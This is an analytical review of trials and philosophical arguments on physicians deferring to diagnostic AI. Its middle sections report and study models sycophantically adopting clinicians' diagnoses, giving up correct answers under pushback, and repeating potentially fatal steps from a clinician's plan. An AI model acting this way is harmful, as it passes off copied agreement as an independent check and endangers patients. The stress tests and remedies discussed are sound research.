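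The comparison is unfair to physicians in one respect. A person can't tell when the red light is coming, while a physician has reasons for thinking the AI has made a mistake in a particular case. Raz's argument has the same gap. He assumes that no other relevant information is available, and that you keep making mistakes at the old rate wherever you still disagree with the authority. But people tend to keep disagreeing where they are most confident, and they may be right more often than usual in those cases. The dermatology physicians were, at 34% compared with 22%. So whether you should always follow the authority depends on how well you pick your exceptions, as well as on the authority's better record.

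Lackey makes a similar objection, arguing that people would do even better by following an authority unless they are certain it is wrong, know it is wrong, or find what it says highly doubtful. The exception for knowledge can't fail, since nobody can know a falsehood, but a physician can't always tell knowledge from a strong hunch. The exception for certainty works only if physicians who feel certain are right more than half the time, and the dermatology study didn't measure how certain they were. Their overrides failed on average, but a much smaller number of very confident ones might have succeeded.

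Lackey also points out that you can always follow an authority without replacing your own reasons with its judgment. You can weigh everything and give the authority so much weight that you always accept its answer. Replacing and weighing then lead to the same answers, so Raz's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Zagzebski and Lackey disagree about how you can reject absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says you may reject the physician as an authority because you trust your belief about the pills more than your belief in the physician. Lackey replies that comparing the two beliefs is still a form of weighing. Lackey seems right, because if your own reasons no longer count, it is hard to see how any advice could strike you as absurd.

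Lackey therefore wants experts treated as advisors, the way a jury treats an expert witness. On this view, a physician who disagrees with an AI should ask what supports its answer and compare that with what supports their own, but need not commit to siding with the more accurate party. Raz and Zagzebski would tell the same physician to adopt the AI's answer if it is more reliable on this kind of question and none of its output has destroyed the physician's trust in it.

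Weighing also helps a physician judge how confident to be. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022), a survey of this debate, describes Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's agreement plus your own good reason supports a belief better than the authority's word alone. The dermatology counts support her argument. The AI was right in 87.5% of decisions overall, but in at least 91% of those where the physician had independently chosen the same answer, and in between 65% and 78% of those where the physician had chosen a different one. The dermatology paper doesn't report how often the two chose the same wrong answer, so the last two figures can't be more exact.

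A physician who considers only the AI's answer would be equally sure of it whether or not it matched their own diagnosis. A physician who weighs the two would also accept the AI's answer in both cases, but with much less confidence when they disagree, and so would have more reason to order another test. When the AI is more accurate, a physician's own diagnosis rarely justifies a different answer and is probably most useful for showing which of the AI's answers need checking.

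Defenders of replacement reply that weighing can count the same evidence twice. If the authority has already considered your reasons, adding them again makes you too confident. Jäger doubts that anyone has spelled this objection out properly. But the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray made this mistake and were less accurate as a result. Weighing does better than replacement only when people do it reasonably well.

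Jäger also describes a middle position, on which it is sometimes appropriate to replace your own reasons with the authority's judgment, for instance when you have no idea of the answer and the authority is known to be highly reliable. This might apply to a resident facing an unfamiliar genetic disease, but it would not apply to a specialist with a definite diagnosis in mind. Jäger says we would not normally call one party an authority for another if the first is right 80% of the time and the second 78%. The AI's 17-point lead in the dermatology study should count as substantial on most views, but some AIs in other trials had no clear lead over physicians.

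Lackey gives the example of Matilda, an oncologist who has a day off when a patient's scans arrive. A competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and Matilda then tells the patient. Lackey agrees that she may know the diagnosis, but thinks she is in no position to state it flatly as his doctor, because she couldn't answer a single question about it. A physician who copies an AI's answer into the chart without being able to explain it is in the same position. That is a good reason to find out why the AI gave its answer before talking to the patient, but not a reason to prefer a different diagnosis.

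### What philosophers of AI advise

Recent papers disagree over whether an AI can be an authority of this kind, but the case for accepting its answers does not depend on its being an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not make an AI an expert or oblige people to rely on its predictions. On this view, a physician does nothing wrong merely by declining to follow a more accurate AI. Yet a nurse who guesses temperatures by touch should still believe a thermometer, which has no expertise. Similarly, if overriding the AI loses 61 right answers and saves 31, physicians would get 30 more right by accepting its answers, even if it isn't an expert.

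Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AIs could be authorities but argues against letting their answers replace a user's own reasons. He thinks the usual objections to such replacement are stronger for AI. Its record of success can make it look infallible, it doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a person might, and it may give no reasons that a physician could use in place of their own. A physician who defers completely may come to depend on the AI without understanding the case at all. This last objection applies less to a chatbot, which can argue for its diagnosis, although that argument may not reflect how it reached the diagnosis.

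Lange's own rule is to defer to a reliable AI by default and to withhold or reconsider in four situations:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which researchers have validated the AI.
- **Reliability undermining.** There is evidence that the AI is systematically biased or keeps making the same errors.
- **Conflicting authority.** A person or another AI of comparable reliability disagrees.
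- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Lange presents this rule as a form of weighing, but outside the four exceptions it matches Zagzebski's advice. A physician's disagreement with the AI is an exception only if the physician is about as reliable as the AI on that kind of question. In the dermatology study, the physicians and the AI had read the same questions, so there was little novel evidence, and the average physician was much less accurate than the AI. Under Lange's rule, most physicians should have accepted nearly every answer.

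But he doubts that many current AIs deserve this default. They would need sustained accuracy in their area, regular checks, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems come closest. Helping users notice exceptions is the hardest requirement to meet. In the 2023 trial, clinicians' accuracy fell by 11 points when they used a systematically biased model, even though this was a clear case of the second exception. The exceptions help only users who can tell when they apply, so evidence of bias will usually have to come from someone who has checked the AI's answers over many patients.

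Physicians can recognize the fourth exception themselves. In a clinic, they often know things that nobody typed into the AI, such as how ill the patient looks or that the pain began after a new medicine. A physician who disagrees with the AI can first check whether the disagreement comes from a fact the AI lacked or only from a different reading of the same facts. If the AI lacked a fact, Lange suggests adding it and asking again, or weighing it oneself. It is safer to leave the physician's favored diagnosis out of the new prompt, because a wrong hunch can pull the model toward the same mistake.

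## Changing the order of opinions and the form of the advice

In the 2023 trial of GPT-4 with 50 physicians, nobody told the physicians when to consult the model or what to do with its reply. Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that determines both. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports how 70 US physicians performed with it on the six vignettes and 19-point rubric from the 2023 trial.

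### A GPT-4 system that compares both opinions

Everett and colleagues customized GPT-4 only through its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze the case independently, rank five possible diagnoses and suggest seven next steps. GPT-4 then combined its analysis with the physician's in a table, where it labeled each diagnosis as the physician's, the AI's or both and briefly critiqued it. Physicians could then question GPT-4 or argue with it.

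Twenty-seven physicians pasted the vignette into the chat and read GPT-4's analysis before writing their answers. They could also consult the table if they wanted to. The other 43 first wrote a full answer using conventional resources. They then pasted it into the chat with the vignette, read GPT-4's analysis and the table, and either revised their answer or kept it.

Physicians scored an average of 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The estimated gains were 9.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). The AI alone had a mean score of 87% and a median of 89.5%.

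The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers. That group's gain is therefore measured against the same physicians' earlier scores, which removes differences in skill but includes any benefit from looking at a case twice. The AI-first group's gain is measured against the scores of different physicians. Physicians who know help is coming might put less effort into a first answer, but there is little sign of this, since physicians without AI scored about the same (74%) in 2023.

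The AI-alone score comes from 30 of GPT-4's first replies to the AI-first group, five per vignette, so no physician's opinion could have influenced it.

Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the scores of AI alone and of physicians using it (p = 0.20). If there were no true difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance about one time in five. This is weak evidence for a gap, but it doesn't show that the scores are equal. If the p-value refers to the 5-point gap between AI alone and the AI-second group, the confidence interval runs from about 3 points in the physicians' favor to 13 points in the AI's. The researchers planned enough cases for a better than 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two orders, so they could easily have missed gaps of 2 to 5 points.

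The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher overall, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so having the AI give its opinion before the physician may be slightly worse, about the same or considerably better.

How well the physicians appear to have done also depends on whether they are compared with AI alone's mean score or its median. Against the mean of 87%, the AI-first group closed 83% of the gap and the AI-second group closed 58%. Against the median, they closed 67% and 47%. The mean is the fairer comparison because the physicians' scores are also means.

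### What physicians changed after seeing the AI's opinion

Because the AI-second group answered every case twice, the researchers could see how each answer changed. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps, worth up to four points, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These counts total 147, although the group completed 146 cases.) The number of answers earning all four points increased from 61 to 88, and eight answers went from zero to four.

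Eleven of the 12 falls were only one point, which may only reflect a grader judging two similar answers differently. But 23 of the 52 rises were also one point. Without the one-point changes, there were 29 rises and one fall. The counts don't show how many of the falls happened because GPT-4 gave bad advice.

The rises add up to 102 points and the falls to 13, a net gain of about 0.6 points per case. The group's gain on the whole rubric was about 1.3 points, so nearly half came from better decisions. This is reassuring, because a physician could also have raised the score by copying GPT-4's findings for and against each diagnosis.

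On these decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups hardly differed on the written findings. The difference in decisions was a secondary outcome, and its interval almost reaches zero, but it fits earlier research on diagnostic programs. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that research as showing that suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis and did little afterwards. The PULSE study of rare hormonal diseases found weak evidence for the opposite.

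If physicians are more easily persuaded by an opinion they read first, showing them the AI's answer first will also make them more likely to accept its errors. This could still improve accuracy overall if the AI is usually right. But a hospital that wants to know when its physicians and its AI disagree has a reason to have physicians answer first, because they can't give an independent answer after reading the AI's.

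### Better design or more experience with AI

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over 2023 to their design. The vignettes and rubric were the same, physicians without AI scored about the same, and AI alone did no better than before (a median of 89.5%, compared with 92%), so the improvement can't be due to easier cases or a stronger model.

The difference between the trials could still be due to chance. The 2023 trial estimated a gain of 2 points from GPT-4, with an interval from −4 to 8. The AI-second group's gain was 4.8 points larger, but the interval for that difference is about −2 to 11 after combining the uncertainty of both trials. The AI-first group's gain was 7.9 points larger, with an interval from about zero to 16. Only the AI-first result is much evidence that anything had changed.

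Experience with AI is another possible cause. Everett and colleagues report that 8% of their participants were first-time users of generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The difference is smaller by the earlier trial's own count, in which eight of 50 physicians (16%) had never used ChatGPT. But regular use had clearly become more common. About 67% of the new participants used generative AI more than once a month, while 42% of the earlier participants used ChatGPT at least that often.

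At the start of every session, a member of the research team also showed the physicians how to copy the vignette into the chat. In 2023, some physicians had to discover for themselves that a chatbot could read a whole case. The demonstration may have mattered as much as anything in the system prompt, although physicians who pasted in the whole case in 2023 did not score higher than those who typed short questions.

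To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign equally experienced physicians to ordinary ChatGPT or the customized version and give both groups the same demonstration. This trial did not do that, so although it is good evidence that physicians can gain most of GPT-4's advantage on these cases, it is much weaker evidence that they need the comparison table to do so.

Perhaps physicians mostly need to see the AI's full answer to the full case, and the rest of the design adds little. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group typed nothing beyond the required vignette and answers, yet all 14 changed something after reading GPT-4's analysis. GPT-4 also failed to show the table in 10% of that group's cases. In the study of rare blood diseases by Yu and colleagues, physicians improved after seeing the AI's candidate diagnoses but did not improve significantly more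 when they tried the same cases again.

### When the model follows the physician

During the sessions, the facilitator noticed that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the physician had just typed. The researchers later checked this with 29 cases from each group, matched by vignette. In the AI-second group, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. As a baseline, the researchers compared the same physicians' diagnoses with the lists GPT-4 had written for the AI-first group before reading any physician's opinion. All three matched in 3% of cases. For next steps, the shares were 52% in the AI-second group and 24% in the baseline comparison.

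The sample covers only two of the six vignettes, and the researchers used another model, GPT-4o, to decide whether two diagnoses matched. But Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave GPT-4o real answers from the trial, 20 times each. GPT-4o's list included at least three of the physician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs when it was given only the vignette, and in 79.4% when it was also given the physician's answer.

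The system prompt had told GPT-4 to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. This instruction was unlikely to work well, because the physician's diagnoses were already in the text GPT-4 was working from. To get an independent analysis from the model, the software has to send the vignette alone, save the reply, and only then send the physician's answer.

Repeating the physician's diagnoses also leaves less room for new ones. If three of GPT-4's five diagnoses are the physician's own, only two can be new. This may be one reason the AI-second group did slightly worse. Those physicians may have held on to their first answers, or they may have received a less useful second opinion than the AI-first group did. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

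The harm is greatest when the physician is wrong. In the simulation by Lopez and colleagues, a mistaken differential diagnosis lowered accuracy by an average of 5.4 points across 21 versions of eight models. Models can also repeat harmful steps from the physician's plan. The researchers added such steps to the imaginary clinician's notes, and clinicians rated how dangerous each one was. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

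### What a model's agreement is worth

A physician who disagrees with a model may try to change its answer by arguing with it. Lopez and colleagues simulated this by asking each model to choose a final diagnosis and then sending it an imaginary clinician's argument for a different one. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it had been right.

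The table shows how often five of the versions switched to the clinician's diagnosis. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the chance that the clinician is right when the model has switched, assuming the clinician and the model were equally likely to be right before the argument.

| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Chance the clinician is right after a switch |
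|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3, no extended reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3, extended reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

When GPT-4o changes its answer to match a physician's, the physician learns almost nothing about who was right, because GPT-4o does this with nearly everyone. The same change by GPT-5 with extended reasoning is much stronger evidence that the physician is right. But that version also kept its own answer in about three quarters of the cases where the clinician was right, so continued disagreement is only weak evidence against the physician. By the same calculation, it lowers the physician's chance of being right from 50% to 44%.

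Some models' answers also depended on whether the clinician gave reasons. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one (45.7%) than when the clinician merely asserted it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%). Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may treat a bare assertion as authoritative clinical judgment, but they did not test this. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

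A model that changes its opinion to match the physician's no longer provides the independent check expected of a second opinion. Agreement is a good reason for confidence, as it was in the dermatology study, only if neither party has copied the other. When a model repeats a physician's error, the physician takes it for independent agreement and becomes more confident. Lopez and colleagues consider this more dangerous than open flattery because the physician can't see it happening.

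Models should still change their answers for good reasons. One physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4 had called a patient's temperature of 99.6 °F a fever, although the usual threshold is 100.4 °F. GPT-4 rightly accepted the correction. A new or corrected fact is evidence about the patient, but a physician's preference for another diagnosis is evidence only to the extent that the physician is reliable.

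A model can respect the physician's authority without giving up its opinion. It can write that cholesterol embolism still seems more likely than bleeding, explain why, and leave the physician to choose the treatment. The physician then makes the final decision but has a reason to reconsider it. Training a model to be agreeable makes it adopt the physician's belief when it only had to accept the physician's decision.

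Lopez and colleagues tested some remedies that don't require retraining. In one, they added a statement from the clinician beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning". Misleading notes then no longer reduced GPT-5's accuracy, and good notes still helped as much as before. A physician who is wrong but certain would not type this, so the software would have to add it for everyone.

Another remedy was to run each case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the models, the share of potentially fatal suggestions that remained fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while about 73% of the helpful ones were kept. For models that give in easily, the researchers recommend asking for the model's opinion before telling it the physician's.

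### Lists and step-by-step explanations

The form of the advice may matter as well as its timing. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed one diagnosis per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or to see GPT-4's advice in one of three forms.

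| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first choice was right | Gain over no AI in points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

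The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognize the AI's errors, while a list of five may make them less likely to think of anything not on it.

The table supports only the second half of this. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation resisted wrong advice about as well as those who saw the full reasoning. Only the list produced a clearly different result, and even that comparison is unreliable, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format and some wrong answers are more tempting than others. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning.

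GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which could explain much of the benefit. Suppose radiologists are right 90% of the time when the AI's first choice is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, whatever the format. An AI that is right 15 percentage points more often would raise their accuracy by 9 points (15 × 0.6). The actual difference between the list and step-by-step groups was 9.7 points.

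The step-by-step explanations may have helped only by making GPT-4 more accurate, and the researchers tried to rule this out in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did best. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared, with the list group at 95.8% and the step-by-step group at 94.0%. Spitzer and colleagues object that this second check discards the cases where advice made the most difference. The objection is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the explanations helped physicians to think.

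Lists may suit some tasks better than others. AMIE's list made physicians' own lists more complete, but the radiologists had to name one diagnosis, and choosing one from a list was still the hardest part of the work. Supporting material does not always help physicians judge an answer either. In the dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, citations gave false reassurance about some of the AI's errors. With each of the three forms of advice, the radiologists still scored lower than GPT-4 alone.

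### Training physicians to use AI

Researchers often recommend training when physicians get little from an AI. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues, 2026) tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course on using AI in clinical reasoning and checking its output. Their average score on multiple-choice questions rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%.

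The physicians could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so most or all of the gain could have come from having the AI rather than from the course. The study had no untrained group for comparison. The researchers gave half of the physicians one set of questions first and the other half the other set, so the second test was not easier overall. Only about a fifth of the eligible physicians who signed up finished the study, and those who did were probably keener on AI than most physicians.

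*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with a stronger design. All the physicians took the training before the researchers randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4o plus conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The training lasted 20 hours and included recognizing when the AI is wrong, according to LUMS, the university in Lahore where study leader Ihsan Ayyub Qazi is a professor. Among the 58 physicians who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on a diagnostic reasoning rubric, and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (interval 22.8 to 32.2).

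This is a much larger gain than in either of the US trials that used the 19-point rubric. The trial shows that trained physicians do much better with GPT-4o than without it. It can't show the "critical need for AI education" asserted in the paper's abstract, because both groups received that education. Untrained physicians might have gained just as much, especially from a starting score of 43%, which leaves far more room for improvement than the 74% or 75% in the US trials.

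Even after 20 hours of training, the physicians with GPT-4o scored 11.5 points lower than GPT-4o alone (interval 5.5 to 17.5). They had closed about 70% of the gap, close to what the US physicians in the AI-first group achieved after a short demonstration. The two trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but these figures give no evidence that a long course does more than a good setup.

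According to LUMS, the physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi attributes this to red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. A course that taught physicians to recognize such cases would be more useful than one that taught general suspicion of the AI.

To measure what training adds, researchers would have to give every physician the AI and only some of them the course. Qazi and colleagues' later trial, in which they planted errors in GPT-4o's suggestions, didn't do this either. It had no untrained group, so nobody can tell whether the course made physicians harder to mislead.

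## Whether the test scores carry over to real patients

In nearly all of the trials described so far, the physicians and the AI read cases that another clinician had already written up. If the AI's lead depends on that preparation, it could shrink or vanish with patients whose cases no one has written up. Researchers have since tested models on hospital records, in simulated hospitals and, in at least one clinic, on real patients. The AI kept its lead over physicians in most of the record and simulation tests, but it had no clear lead in the clinic.

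### What a vignette leaves out

A vignette includes the patient's answers, so nobody taking the test has to think of the questions. With a real patient, a hurried physician might forget to ask some of them, while a chatbot can keep asking for as long as the patient will type, so leaving out the interview may hide an advantage of the AI. It may also hide a weakness, because a text-based chatbot can't hear that a patient is short of breath or see that she hesitates before answering.

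Leaving out the physical examination clearly favors the AI. A text model can't press on a patient's abdomen, but a vignette that mentions tenderness on the lower right side gives it the result of someone else's examination. The AI would lose little in a hospital where nurses and physicians record such findings well, but a patient at home with a chatbot has nobody to do the examination.

The person who writes a vignette usually knows the diagnosis and keeps the findings that bear on it. This makes the case easier for both models and physicians, and it is hard to predict which benefit more. The irrelevant notes in a real chart may mislead a model, and a physician with ten minutes may not have time to read them.

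Vignettes also tend to include the test results needed for the diagnosis. In a clinic, someone has to notice that a tired man with low sodium and darkened skin has not had his cortisol measured. Models may be good at this. Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview which test to order next in 136 of the *New England Journal of Medicine* conference cases, and two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%. But the histories in those cases were already complete, so the model did not have to notice that a patient had left something out.

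A physician can treat a patient, wait a few days and change the diagnosis. Most vignette tests score only one answer, so a wrong first guess counts as an error even if a follow-up visit would have corrected it. This probably understates how well physicians do in practice, at least for diseases that allow time for a correction. Models may also be worse at revising a diagnosis than at making one. According to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, a model with near-perfect scores on medical knowledge may still do poorly on SCT-Bench, which tests whether it changes its reasoning appropriately when new and conflicting information arrives.

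### A newer model on the older vignettes

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the vignettes from both of the GPT-4 trials and compared its median scores with those from the original trials.

| | Diagnosis (six vignettes) | Management (five vignettes) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |

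No physician in this comparison used o1-preview. On management cases, physicians with GPT-4 had matched GPT-4 alone, so o1-preview's 41.9-point adjusted lead over those physicians (95% confidence interval 31.8 to 52.0) mostly measures how much better the newer model was. It is not evidence that physicians would have ignored o1-preview's advice.

On diagnosis, o1-preview answered each vignette only once, and its leads over GPT-4 and both groups of physicians were not statistically significant. In both comparisons, the graders marked o1-preview's answers separately from the physicians'. They therefore presumably knew that a model had written o1-preview's answers, and may have been more or less strict than the graders in the original trials.

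The researchers also used 20 virtual patients from a teaching program that reveals each patient's details in four stages. They scored each answer on a ten-point scale for how well it documented its reasoning. o1-preview had a perfect score in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents. They also used a measure closer to patient safety, the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses listed at the triage stage. o1-preview's median was 92%, not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, attendings or residents. This comparison included only 18 cases and could have missed a real difference, but it suggests that a large lead in written reasoning need not mean a large lead in catching dangerous diseases.

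*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a 2024 preprint, claimed superhuman performance in every experiment. The published paper dropped "superhuman" from its title and acknowledges that the researchers did not always find robust improvements over earlier models, for example on the cannot-miss diagnoses and the six older vignettes.

### Emergency-room records

The emergency-room experiment in the same paper is a better guide to practice, because the researchers took the text directly from the health records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. At three stages of each patient's care, o1 and two attending internists each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists, who did not know the source of each list, judged whether the list contained the true diagnosis or something very close.

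| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients at triage, eight at the emergency physician's evaluation and two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at the third. At admission, the two physicians differed by seven patients, so the choice of physician mattered more than the choice between Physician 1 and o1.

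These results are good evidence that o1's lead did not depend on carefully edited cases. The lead was largest when the record contained the least information. A model that can quickly list many possible diseases may have its greatest advantage at that stage, because later test results point any competent reader toward the answer. But hospital staff had questioned and examined the patients, decided which tests to run, and written the notes that o1 read.

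The internists also had an unusual task, diagnosing patients they could not see. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects that a press release credited the model with better emergency-room decisions, when its task was to give a second opinion. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency physicians often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first and who can go home.

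Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raises the more serious problem that the paper has no analysis of where or for whom o1 fails. With 76 patients, the researchers could not have learned much about any one group, such as elderly patients or those who speak little English.

*Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis of emergency internal medicine diseases*, a Chinese hospital study, also found that models diagnosed real emergency cases more accurately than physicians. It used the records of 154 patients from early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gave the right main diagnosis in 90.0% of cases, and GPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for 15 junior emergency physicians. More experienced physicians might have matched the models.

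In both hospital studies, the physicians worked without AI. Judging by the vignette trials, physicians who could consult o1 would probably have narrowed its lead, which was almost zero at admission.

### Ordering tests in a simulated hospital

A model that reads a finished record doesn't have to decide what information to gather. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested that skill with MIRA, an AI that can take actions in a simulated hospital record system. They used the records of real emergency patients from the same Boston hospital. MIRA questioned a second language model, which played the patient and answered only from the patient's recorded history. MIRA then requested examination findings, blood tests and scans, received the real results, and chose a diagnosis and treatment. According to *Toward a test of medical AI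 superintelligence*, MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024.

MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly. Four board-certified physicians, using the same system and questioning the same simulated patient, were correct in 78.1%, and a group of two board-certified physicians and four residents was correct in 71.1%. MIRA's lead over the four board-certified physicians was widest for pancreatitis, at 95.2% compared with 78.6%, and they scored equally on pancreatic cancer.

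This is stronger evidence than a vignette score, because MIRA had to choose what information to request. It requested the physical examination in 97.1% of cases, compared with 87.8% for the board-certified physicians. It also requested 51.1% of the hospital's original blood measurements, while the physicians requested 28.3%. The physicians requested slightly more scans, so MIRA's advantage did not come from ordering every expensive test.

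But the ordering system may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. Hospitals let a physician order a standard panel of blood tests at once. Ferber and colleagues left out such panels to make the task harder, so everyone had to choose from 246 separate laboratory tests. This is far more tedious for a person than for a program, and some of MIRA's lead may come from the physicians ordering too few tests as a result. In the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), one referee called it "a task that was optimized for an AI agent not a human".

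Referees also criticized the first version for comparing MIRA only with the mixed group of six. Ferber and colleagues then added the board-certified group, which MIRA beat by about 10 points, compared with 17 for the mixed group. None of the physicians specialized in emergency medicine. The researchers explain that it is not a separate specialty in Germany, where they work.

The choice of cases limits the result further. Every patient had one of eight diseases, and the researchers kept only patients whose emergency-department diagnosis matched the final one, to exclude cases that nobody could have diagnosed on the first day. This also excluded patients whom the emergency staff had misdiagnosed, the patients who would benefit most from a second opinion. MIRA might have caught many of these mistakes, or it might have repeated them.

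In a separate test, a modified MIRA decided whether to admit each patient in 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). It admitted all 38 patients who needed admission, along with nine of the 42 who could have gone home. Erring toward admission is sensible if missing a sick patient is much worse than filling a bed unnecessarily, but the extra admissions would matter in a crowded hospital.

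Ferber and colleagues also changed the simulated patients, for example by making them anxious or having them speak only German. They describe MIRA's accuracy as stable, which is too generous. Changing the patient's sex lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 17.5), although the drop was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six changes. With only 80 cases per change, the test could miss a substantial weakness in MIRA.

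In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) had an AI manage four acute cases in a medical simulator, where it had to interpret text, audio and scans as the patient's condition changed. It stabilized the patients and solved complex cases. The researchers compared it with more than 14,000 attempts by medical students but only one expert emergency physician, so the study is better evidence that the AI is competent than that it outperforms experienced physicians.

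### From actors to patients

Google's AMIE can both interview patients and diagnose written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarizes three studies in which AMIE and primary care physicians held text conversations with actors playing patients. AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 78% of 159 scenarios, compared with 66% for the physicians. When the actors could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and documents, a later version had the right diagnosis in its top three in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the physicians.

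The third study covered repeated visits. Evaluators judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of 100 scenarios, compared with 72% for the physicians. Nature Asia describes AMIE's management reasoning overall as equal to the physicians', with more precise treatments and investigations. AMIE's developers still consider it "not ready for real-world translation", according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*.

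In all three studies, the physicians had to work by text chat, which few of them normally do. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, now built on Google's Gemini 2.5, at a Boston primary care clinic where the clinicians could work as usual. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent appointments described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, while a physician watched in case of danger. Up to five days later, the patients saw a physician or nurse practitioner in the usual way. Researchers checked the records after eight weeks to establish the final diagnosis.

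Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). That diagnosis was in the top three in 75% of cases and first in 56%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference in the quality of AMIE's and the clinicians' lists, or in the safety and appropriateness of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

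The conditions of the comparison favored the clinicians. They could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE could do neither, and researchers sent them AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses. In 44 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they had reviewed this material. Most of them therefore had AI assistance in a fairly natural form, along with information the AI lacked. In that setting, AMIE alone had no measurable advantage over them.

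A study of 98 patients could miss a modest difference, so this result does not prove that the two were equal. The patients also differed from those in the vignettes. The clinic excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and many of the remaining complaints were probably common in primary care. Physicians may need less help with these than with a journal's hardest cases.

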